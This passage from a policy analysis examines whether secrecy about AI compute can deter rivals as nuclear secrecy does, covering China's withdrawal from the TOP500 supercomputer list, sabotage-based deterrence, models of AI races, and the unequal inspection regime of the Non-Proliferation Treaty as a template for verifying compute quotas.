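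Trust also affected how much China would show. In the 1980s and 1990s, when relations were good, American scientists visited almost all the places where China developed its nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. Chinese officials knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The visits stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and American attempts to restart the visits failed. China had allowed them when it had fewer ways to protect its weapons than it has now, so a small arsenal did not rule out openness. But the Americans saw laboratories and test sites, and Wu does not mention any visit to the tunnels where China kept its missiles.

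## Whether secrecy about compute can deter

China's nuclear secrecy protected missiles that it could use to retaliate, whereas hiding a compute cluster would only make rivals suspect that China is less far behind than it seems. This difference weakens the argument that Beijing should get a larger quota as compensation for letting inspectors count its chips. That request would be reasonable if Beijing relied on secrecy about its compute as it did on nuclear secrecy, because inspections would then take away a deterrent as well as trade secrets.

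### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Hiding a few compute clusters deters an attack less than hiding a few missiles, because a state can retaliate with a few missiles but can't compete with a few clusters. Suppose a weaker state has 20 missiles and 20 equal clusters, and an attacker with five times its compute finds and destroys 16 of each. The four remaining missiles could still destroy four cities, so the attack on the missiles has failed. But the attacker now has 25 times the weaker state's compute, so the attack on the clusters has largely worked. An attacker that only wants to slow a rival down therefore doesn't need to find every cluster.

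Advanced AI might eventually give a state a way to retaliate even after losing most of its data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes among the possible products of such AI a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. To be sure it could still use that weapon, the state would have to hide copies of the model's weights, which fit on a few disks, and enough chips to run them. Keeping its total number of chips secret would add little to that assurance.

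A missile can sit in a tunnel for years and lose little of its value, but a cluster is useful only while it runs, when it draws power, gives off heat and produces models. If the public can use those models, outsiders can roughly guess the compute behind them. Unlike a missile launcher, a data center also can't drive away after a satellite has photographed it.

A government that overestimates a rival's nuclear force may decide not to attack. With compute, there is usually no attack to call off, and the obvious response to an overestimate is to buy more chips. Bessent treated Chinese progress as a reason to go faster when he said that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. Doubt about how much compute China has would probably strengthen that argument in Washington.

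### What secrecy could still protect

Secrecy about compute could still serve the weaker state in three ways. First, it could protect data centers from sabotage or attack, since an attacker can't target a site it hasn't found. This protects only the hidden sites. If half of the 20 clusters in the example were hidden, an attack that destroyed the other 10 would widen the gap from 5:1 to 10:1, which is bad for the weaker state but much better than 25:1.

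Secrecy about compute could also protect a state's supplies from the rival's trade officials, who might tighten export controls if the state looked strong and close any supply routes that inspectors exposed.

The third possibility is closest to nuclear deterrence. A leading state that was sure it could pull decisively ahead might refuse any limit and race, but doubt about its rival's position might make it hesitate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In that model, a confident frontrunner may choose to race if everyone knows what it takes to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), whereas neither side can be certain of winning if nobody knows. This uncertainty is about the technology, however, and a government that is unsure about its rival's chips may react quite differently.

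### China's withdrawal from the TOP500 list

The best evidence that China treats computing figures as sensitive comes from supercomputers. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since 1993, using results that operators submit from a standard test called Linpack. Chinese machines topped 11 of the 20 lists from 2010 to 2019, according to Global Times' *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024).

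In June 2019 China kept its newest Shuguang supercomputers off the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. They could do more than 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), while the top American machine had recorded 148.6. Unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that decision makers did not want to aggravate trade tensions (*China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'*). Days after the list came out, the United States still added five Chinese supercomputer developers to its Entity List, which effectively stopped them from buying American technology.

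In November 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform reported that two Chinese machines had passed an exaflop (a thousand petaflops) on Linpack that March, before any machine elsewhere. China entered neither in the Top500 ranking, the most striking of its omissions from the list. Its researchers instead described work done on the machines in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award. In April, a month after the Linpack runs, Washington blacklisted seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations.

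In 2022, the American machine Frontier officially became the first to reach an exaflop. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500 supercomputer list, said of China's new supercomputers, "We know they exist", but their performance "remains a mystery" because the organizers had received no test results. An anonymous Chinese scientist said in the same South China Morning Post article, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that research institutions had "indefinitely halted" giving data to the list. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, warned against assuming an order from the top, since some universities still sent data to ranking bodies. Dongarra has since said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, which makes an order more likely.

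In May 2024 the organizers said that China "did not report a single new machine for this new list" (quoted in insideHPC, *At ISC 2024*, 2024). The number of Chinese entries had been falling for two years.

| Edition of the list | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |
| June 2024 | 80 | 168 |
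| November 2024 | 62 | 172 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The last two rows come from DIGITIMES and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The speed needed to enter the list rises with almost every edition, so a country that submits nothing new gradually drops off. The decline therefore does not mean that Chinese machines disappeared.

insideHPC (2025) dates the end of Chinese participation to 2017, Jon Peddie Research (2026) to 2019, and a Reuters report to 2023. The later dates are probably more accurate for ordinary machines, because China still had the most entries of any country in 2022. For the fastest machines, the evidence points to 2019.

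### The reason Chinese sources give

The 2024 editorial in the state-run Global Times argued that it was natural for Chinese scientists to stay away because companies that did well on the list risked American blacklisting and harsher sanctions. According to Asia Financial, Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that China had faster machines than those at the top of the list, but Beijing feared a tougher American response if it boasted about them.

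Neither explanation mentions deterring an attack or discouraging the United States from racing ahead. The claim that China relies on compute secrecy as a deterrent is therefore an inference, drawn mainly from its nuclear practice, and should be treated as one unless a Chinese official or strategist makes the claim. The supercomputer evidence is evidence against it. A weak state that tries to deter by creating doubt hopes its rival will overestimate it, but China kept quiet about machines that would have made it look stronger. This is closer to Slantchev's strong state, which poses as weak so that its rival will not prepare.

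The silence gave China little visible protection against sanctions. Washington blacklisted Chinese supercomputing organizations in 2019, 2021 and October 2023, when it added 13. A Chinese machine at the top of the supercomputer rankings might have brought harsher measures sooner, but nobody can check that.

Absence from the list also does not prove secrecy. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois does not submit results either. Nor do most of the big American cloud companies, although they own far more AI compute than the government laboratories near the top. The list's organizers, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), estimated that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. China's withdrawal shows how it handled its scientific and military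 flagships under the threat of sanctions, but it is little evidence of how Beijing would treat a count of its AI chips.

### Why China sometimes reveals its compute

China ended its silence in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that had never appeared on the TOP500 list, entered at number one with 2.198 exaflops, about a fifth faster than the American El Capitan. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported its processor core count, its power use of 42.2 megawatts and its scores on other tests. LineShine kept first place in November.

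China disclosed LineShine's speed but not its supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* notes that nobody has confirmed who designed the machine's main processor or which factory made it. An American export official would want both facts. Sanctions could hardly hurt the machine itself, because it uses no Western accelerators, which leaves Washington few parts to cut off, and the center that houses it has been on the Entity List since 2021.

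A state that hides its compute gives up the benefits of displaying it. Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, was surprised less by the speed of China's LineShine supercomputer than by the fact that China "want recognition for it", according to The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). In the same report, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought Beijing wanted to persuade the world that export controls were useless, but said the details did not support that claim because LineShine contains no advanced AI chips. On a test closer to AI work, LineShine managed 7.92 exaflops against 16.7 for the American El Capitan.

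Huawei has also been open about its AI chips, after years of saying very little. In September 2025 it announced release dates for new Ascend chips up to 2028 and plans for systems that would join thousands of them. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, admitted that a single Huawei chip trailed Nvidia's and argued that large clusters could make up the difference. The company needs this publicity to sell chips. A Chinese firm that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to rewrite software, and it won't do so unless it expects a better Huawei chip in two or three years. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so it has less to fear from attention than a company that still buys American parts.

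*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons for firms to reveal progress, including signaling strength and commitment and pushing cautious competitors out of a race. Beijing is unlikely to push Washington out of AI. But if Washington became convinced that China could make enough chips of its own, the case for keeping American chips from China would weaken, and Beijing might be in a better position to bargain for a larger quota.

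China even publishes a national total for its "intelligent computing" capacity. Xie Cun, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, put it at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). If the ministry measured 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, this equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, since an H100 does almost one petaflop at that precision. That is more than twice the number of chips Epoch AI attributed to China. The comparison is rough, because the ministry may count old or idle chips and outsiders cannot check its total.

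The case for a nuclear parallel is weaker because Beijing publishes a total for its computing, which it has never done for its warheads. But it does not say which chips make up the total, who owns them or where they are. Inspections that only confirmed the total would reveal little new unless it were inflated, while a breakdown by chip type, supplier and address would reveal much more.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

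Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that one state might use advanced AI to dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect other states to sabotage such a project before this happens, first by covert means such as degrading a training run through a cyberattack, and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. If every state expects sabotage, they argue, none will try for dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

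MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state threatens to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The threat therefore works only if rivals can see what the project is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this arrangement the "Threat of Sabotage" and says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend transparency into data centers, clear communication about the steps of escalation, and building data centers far from cities.

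The same threat gives each state a reason to hide. A project that rivals cannot find is safe from them, whether its owner wants to dominate the world or only to keep its hospitals running. But hiding also makes a state look as if it is bidding for dominance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival expects to lose 40 if such a bid succeeds and 10 if it attacks. The rival will attack if the chance that the state is making a bid, multiplied by the chance that an attack would stop it, is more than 25%.

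| What the state hides | Rival's estimate that it is bidding for dominance | Chance that an attack would stop the bid | Expected gain from attacking, before the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Some of its sites | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| Nearly all of its sites | 50% | 20% | 4 |

A state is safe if it is fully open about its compute or hides almost all of it, and in danger in between. A large country would struggle to hide nearly all of its data centers, because the biggest ones show up in satellite images. Hiding some sites could therefore be worse for China than openness, although a planner who thought the rival would suspect the worst anyway would disagree. Secrecy about location is the part of the nuclear reasoning that applies best to compute, but it too works only when a state can hide a great deal.

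Critics of MAIM have concentrated on escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the regime threatens military conflict even if its designers keep bombing as a last resort, and that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and every suspicion would raise the question of whether to go to open war. On this argument, securing American model weights against theft would make the deterrent more dangerous.

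The precedents are not very reassuring either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets could threaten the saboteur with nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, except possibly North Korea, which kept building them anyway. China and the United States could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A government may therefore doubt that its rival would bomb a data center, in which case the threat would not deter it.

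It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining escalation thresholds and surveilling rival projects are open-ended problems without a purely technical solution. A quota would supply a simpler trigger, which is whether a state holds more chips than it is allowed. But the rival would still have to discover the excess, and if the state had agreed to declare its sites, the rival would know where to direct any sabotage.

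### When knowing a rival's position increases the danger

Economists and political scientists have modeled what happens when competitors learn how far ahead or behind they are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model in 2016. Each competitor has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity, or how much a competitor minds a rival winning.

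Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the trailing state can expect (1 − e)s. It could instead win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it about s − Δ. It will do so if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader cannot choose more safety than Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, without losing the race. With total enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows 80% safety, while a lead of 0.2 allows only 20% and leaves an 80% risk of disaster. Information about capabilities is dangerous when it shows the leader that a rival is close.

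The table gives the average risk of disaster that the model implies for two states with total enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the same three conditions.

| Maximum capability μ | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Each government knows roughly how much compute it has itself, so inspection would move both from the third column to the fourth. With total enmity, this never lowers the risk. But with half as much enmity and μ = 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42%, because the trailing state minds losing less and the leader can take more precautions once it knows that it leads.

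The model also assumes that the state with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. If a state's score is half a point higher than its rival's, it wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10. Public information has two opposing effects in their model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, in which case the second effect outweighs the first.

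No one knows how decisive a race in AI would be, but the available figures suggest that compute alone is not decisive. China has had a fraction of America's chips, yet its best models have stayed close to America's. If a large lead in chips gives only a small and uncertain lead in models, then by the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing chip counts should lower the risk, because it would show that the two states are far apart. Publishing exact measures of model quality might show that they are nearly level, which would be dangerous. This is a reason, besides protecting trade secrets, for inspectors to count chips and not examine models.

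The effect on the weaker state is harder to predict. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and not very capable does not use a risky technology until it catches up. People may be less patient than that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove them towards unsafe development. If governments behave like the participants, an accurate count that showed China to be far behind could make it more reckless, although governments have ministries that may restrain them and players in a short game do not.

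These models all assume that nobody has agreed to stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models something closer to an agreement. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would harm both becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. Under some conditions, both firms can keep to a safe pace without a contract because each expects the other to race if it races. This is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time before releasing them, and the same would probably apply to states. Secrecy might make a leading state less confident of winning a race, but it would also make that state less willing to accept a cap, because it could not tell whether its rival was complying.

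## The unequal inspections of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, international inspectors check civilian nuclear plants in almost every country that has them, but only a few of the plants in the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Most governments have tolerated this for more than fifty years, which gives a negotiator some reason to hope that a weaker state would accept stricter inspection of its compute than the leading state does. However, the states that accepted stricter nuclear inspection got things in return that a compute agreement might not offer, and China has never been one of those states.

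### Two classes of state

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only five countries had done so, and China was the last. The five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commit to pursuing disarmament, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

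The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, carries out the inspections. Its safeguards consist of these inspections and the accounting that supports them, and they check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. A non-nuclear state that signs on these terms accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities, apart from ore it is still mining or processing. According to the IAEA, only three non-nuclear members of the treaty had no such agreement in force at the end of 2024.

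The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to give the IAEA any access, but each has made a "voluntary offer" that lets inspectors into civilian sites the state has chosen to make available.

| | Non-nuclear states | Nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | No limit on numbers |
| Material open to inspection | All material in peaceful use | Material at sites the state has put on a list |
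| Moving inspected material to weapons | Forbidden | Allowed |

Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in time. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to notice the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. These two figures serve the same purpose as the hidden margin and the response window in a compute agreement. To copy this system, governments would first have to agree on a number of chips and a number of months.

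### The quarrel over industrial secrets

In 1967 the governments drafting the treaty expected inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, which included West Germany and Italy, opposed this, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*, a State Department history. They feared that inspectors would interfere with their plants and learn trade secrets from their buildings and records, while American competitors faced neither problem. West German industry was just beginning to sell reactors abroad. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

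Negotiators failed to write inspections of the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the main industrial countries joining. On December 2 President Johnson said the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers mattered to them, and the bureau credits the offers with helping to win over key industrialized countries.

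The non-nuclear states also won limits on what inspectors could see in their plants. West German researchers had argued that inspectors could track nuclear material by measuring it at a few places in a plant, such as where uranium powder goes in and where finished fuel comes out, without watching everything in between. The treaty's preamble endorsed the idea. Nearly 50 governments then negotiated INFCIRC/153 in a committee that finished in March 1971. Its paragraph 76 gives inspectors on routine visits access only to the records and to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance.

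Other paragraphs protect secrets more directly. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the IAEA must be willing to study the drawings in that country instead of taking copies to Vienna. A state can ask inspectors to treat a secret process step as a closed box and measure only what enters and leaves it. It can also reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. West Germany valued the right to reject inspectors because it did not want experts from the Soviet bloc in its plants.

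West Germany and Italy signed the treaty in 1969 and Japan in 1970, but they ratified it only in 1975 or 1976, once they knew how the inspections would work. They had given up on equal inspection and used their bargaining power to make the inspections less intrusive. In 2001 Mahley complained that a visitor could learn an American company's secrets by looking around. America's allies had made much the same complaint about an American treaty in 1967, and Chinese and American chip companies could each make it about inspectors from the other country.

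### How much inspection a plant can receive

Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 caps the routine inspection of each plant in person-days. A person-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. The cap depends on the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms (E). A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so material closer to bomb grade counts for much more per kilogram.

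| Type of plant | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with 5 effective kilograms or less | One visit |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| All other plants | 100 person-days plus an allowance that grows with E |

A factory that makes reactor fuel from 400 kilograms of plutonium a year has a cap of 30 × √400 = 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors to work 300 days each. A plant with 10,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% has the same cap, because 10,000 × 0.2² is also 400.

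Because the formula uses a square root, the cap on inspection grows more slowly than the amount of material. A factory with 1,600 kilograms of plutonium has a cap of 1,200 person-days, only twice the cap for a factory with 400 kilograms. If the owner split the same material equally among four factories, their caps would add up to 2,400. A country can therefore lower its total cap by concentrating its material in a few places, which also makes the material easier to guard.

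If a compute agreement copied this formula, a country that spread its chips over more sites would be open to more inspection. Suppose E stood for thousands of H100-equivalents, and China kept its 3 million in 30 sites of 100,000 each. The cap would be 300 person-days per site and 9,000 in total. If China spread the same chips over 300 sites of 10,000 each, to make them harder to destroy, the total would roughly triple to about 28,500. These figures leave out the floor of 450 person-days per site.

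These figures are ceilings. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum that works, and take account of how good the country's own accounting is and whether those who run it are independent of the plant operators. Inspectors mostly verify the country's records instead of building their own. The IAEA must normally give a day's notice for plants with the most dangerous material and a week for others, although it can make some visits unannounced.

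An inspection mainly produces a figure for material unaccounted for, the difference between what the books show and what inspectors measure. In a large plant it is never exactly zero. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing within the measurement error, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors use seals and cameras to make up for part of this uncertainty. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes.

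### Inspection in the nuclear-weapon states

Johnson's promise sounded close to equal treatment. The agreement that implemented it, signed in 1977 and in force from 1980, gave the United States far more control over inspections than any non-nuclear state has. The United States alone decides which sites are eligible, and can remove a site that becomes important to national security. It can also move nuclear material from an inspected site to a secret one. The stated purpose, in the preamble, was to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The inspections were never meant to find out whether the United States was making nuclear weapons, since it was doing so openly.

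Money limited the inspections further. The United States and Britain had about as many eligible plants as there were plants in all the non-nuclear states, so inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA fully inspect only plants with advanced designs or in fields where countries competed for business, and Italy, Japan and West Germany supported the idea. It addressed their concern about commercial competition, since inspecting an old American reactor would not have helped a German company sell a new one.

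In 1980 the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible sites. In early 1981 the IAEA chose three for full inspection, two power reactors and a fuel factory, and it changed the selection about every two years. It could also require other plants to submit designs and accounts, without visiting them regularly. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial American factory that made power-reactor fuel for one arrangement or the other. It inspected a new centrifuge plant, the kind of advanced technology competitors cared about most, from 1983 until the Department of Energy ended the project in 1985. Later inspections covered nuclear material the United States declared surplus to its defense needs.

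China made its offer last, in 1985, a year after joining the IAEA. Its delegate, Zhou Ping, surprised the agency's annual conference by offering to place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, but he did not name any. A later account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the 1985 declaration as covering "its civilian nuclear facilities", without the word "some". China and the IAEA signed the *Agreement of 20 September 1988*, which took effect a year later, more than two years before China joined the NPT.

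By 2004 China had submitted nine sites for possible inspection. The sites inspectors have visited include a uranium enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges, so China has experience admitting foreigners to a sensitive factory. But China chose the plant, and the IAEA was not checking a limit on what China could produce.

In 2024 IAEA inspectors did more than 3,000 rounds of checks at over 1,300 facilities. In recent years they have selected only about ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, under 1% of the total, although those states have more than half of the world's power reactors. The IAEA's 2024 conclusion for these five states therefore covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities".

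### The Additional Protocol

Limiting routine access to strategic points made the inspections easier to accept but left gaps. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. Iraq was working on a secret enrichment program in other buildings at the center, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

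INFCIRC/153 allowed "special inspections" beyond the agreed points, but the IAEA had to consult the state first and needed either its agreement or a formal decision by the agency's board. The IAEA tried to use this power in North Korea in 1993, after inspectors found that plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors to the sites and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal for almost ten years. The IAEA's reliance on American pictures would interest Beijing, since an international body inspecting Chinese data centers would probably also depend on Washington for its best leads.

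In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that adds it to its safeguards agreement declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with a day's notice, and can take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work. The state can protect commercial secrets during a visit. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

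A state that signs can get fewer routine inspections. Once the IAEA is satisfied that the state has no undeclared material, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and relax its checks. It normally tries to detect missing spent reactor fuel within three months, but in these states it allows a year, because spent fuel is of little use for weapons without a secret plant to extract the plutonium. An ordinary power reactor may then get one regular inspection a year instead of four, plus a few at random.

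A compute agreement could offer the same exchange. If a state opened its chip factories and purchase records, inspectors would have less reason to keep returning to its data centers. This would suit the United States better than China, because China has more to lose from opening its factories and records, while the United States has more to lose from visits to its data centers.

In 2002, China became the first nuclear-weapon state with an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol mainly covers China's nuclear dealings with non-nuclear states, so it helps the IAEA find secret programs elsewhere but reveals little about China's own nuclear program.

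### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil has gone further than any other large non-nuclear state in testing how much inspection it can refuse. Brazil and Argentina had run nuclear programs outside international control. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, and to admit IAEA inspectors. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It put panels around the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium, to hide them from inspectors. Brazil said it had developed an original design and wanted to protect it from competitors. The IAEA wanted a better view. Late that year they compromised, and inspectors got access to the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not to the machines themselves.

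The compromise still let inspectors check the plant's accounts by measuring the uranium that went in and out. But covering the centrifuges could also hide where their technology came from, and some outside experts suspected that Brazil had copied a European design. Inspectors could not settle that question without seeing what Brazil said was secret. A Chinese data center would pose the same problem if its managers covered the markings on its chips, because inspectors could not tell whether the managers were protecting a new Huawei design or hiding smuggled Nvidia chips.

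Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol. Its officials argue that two agencies already inspect its plants, that its constitution forbids nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear-weapon states should make progress on disarmament before asking others for more. The navy also wants to protect the technology of a submarine reactor it is developing. Refusing has had few consequences for Brazil. When the main nuclear exporters tightened their rules on selling enrichment technology in 2011, they accepted Brazil's arrangement with Argentina as an alternative to the protocol.

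Since 1970, the inspection burden on non-nuclear states has grown only as far as each state has agreed to. The treaty requires them to accept safeguards under INFCIRC/153, but the stricter Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a country as large as Brazil could refuse it for decades without leaving the system.

### Why the inequality has lasted

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Inspections are only part of the reason there are so few nuclear powers, since most countries had neither the money nor the wish to build a bomb. But Japan, West Germany and several others could have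 built one and accepted permanent inspection instead.

West Germany and Japan could accept unequal inspections because American nuclear weapons protected them, West Germany through NATO and Japan through its own alliance with Washington. Neither needed a hidden arsenal to deter the Soviet Union. Many other members got security from inspections of their neighbors. A country that worries about the state next door gains more from having that state's reactors checked than it loses by opening its own. Brazil and Argentina are the clearest example, since each gave up a possible advantage over the other.

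The treaty also protects its members' right to nuclear technology. Since 1992 the main exporters have required safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material before selling it a reactor. A government that wanted cheap electricity from imported plants therefore had to accept inspections, even if it resented them.

Most of these states were not the chief rivals of the power that most wanted the inspections. If an inspector in a Japanese plant had passed something to Washington, the leak would have hurt Japan commercially but not militarily. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that such inspections carried little danger and that the unequal system would survive among friends and minor powers, as it has.

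### Why it may not work between great powers

China would meet none of these conditions in a compute agreement with the United States. It would get no American security guarantee, its most powerful rival would be asking for the inspections, and no neighbor would accept a matching limit. Washington could offer to sell it better chips, the closest equivalent to the civil nuclear technology offered under the NPT, but American officials have so far treated withholding those chips as a goal in itself.

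China has also never accepted the inferior position in the nuclear system. In the NPT's early years, it denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and it joined only in 1992, as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Most countries that faced a dangerous rival and would have had to join as non-nuclear states stayed out. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, refused to sign and still calls the treaty discriminatory, and Pakistan stayed out because India did.

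Under the NPT, only the non-nuclear states have a limit that inspectors can check, because the five nuclear states may build as many warheads as they like, so unequal inspections make some sense. A compute quota would cap both sides, and each would want proof that the other was keeping to its number. An American offer modeled on Johnson's, with a few civilian data centers open to inspectors and the rest off the list, might reassure Chinese companies about fair competition. But Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about whether the United States had more chips than it was allowed.

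Rival great powers that agreed to limit their own weapons have usually accepted unequal reductions with equal inspection. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, but each had the same right to inspect the other. This is a more promising model for unequal compute quotas than the NPT.

In an unequal agreement between rivals, the American and Chinese inspection teams could still borrow one part of the NPT system and use the same formula to decide how long to spend at a site of a given size. If every site held 100,000 chips and the American and Chinese quotas were 15 million and 3 million, American sites would get five times as many person-days in total because there would be five times as many of them. Neither government could say that the other had an easier rule, although China would still object that the same visit burdens it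 more.

### Complaints at the 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference in New York ended on May 22 with no agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, said he did not put forward the eight-page draft because he knew there was no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

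The main dispute was about Iran. Under the draft, Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Many states, including Western ones, also wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran refused the wording and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

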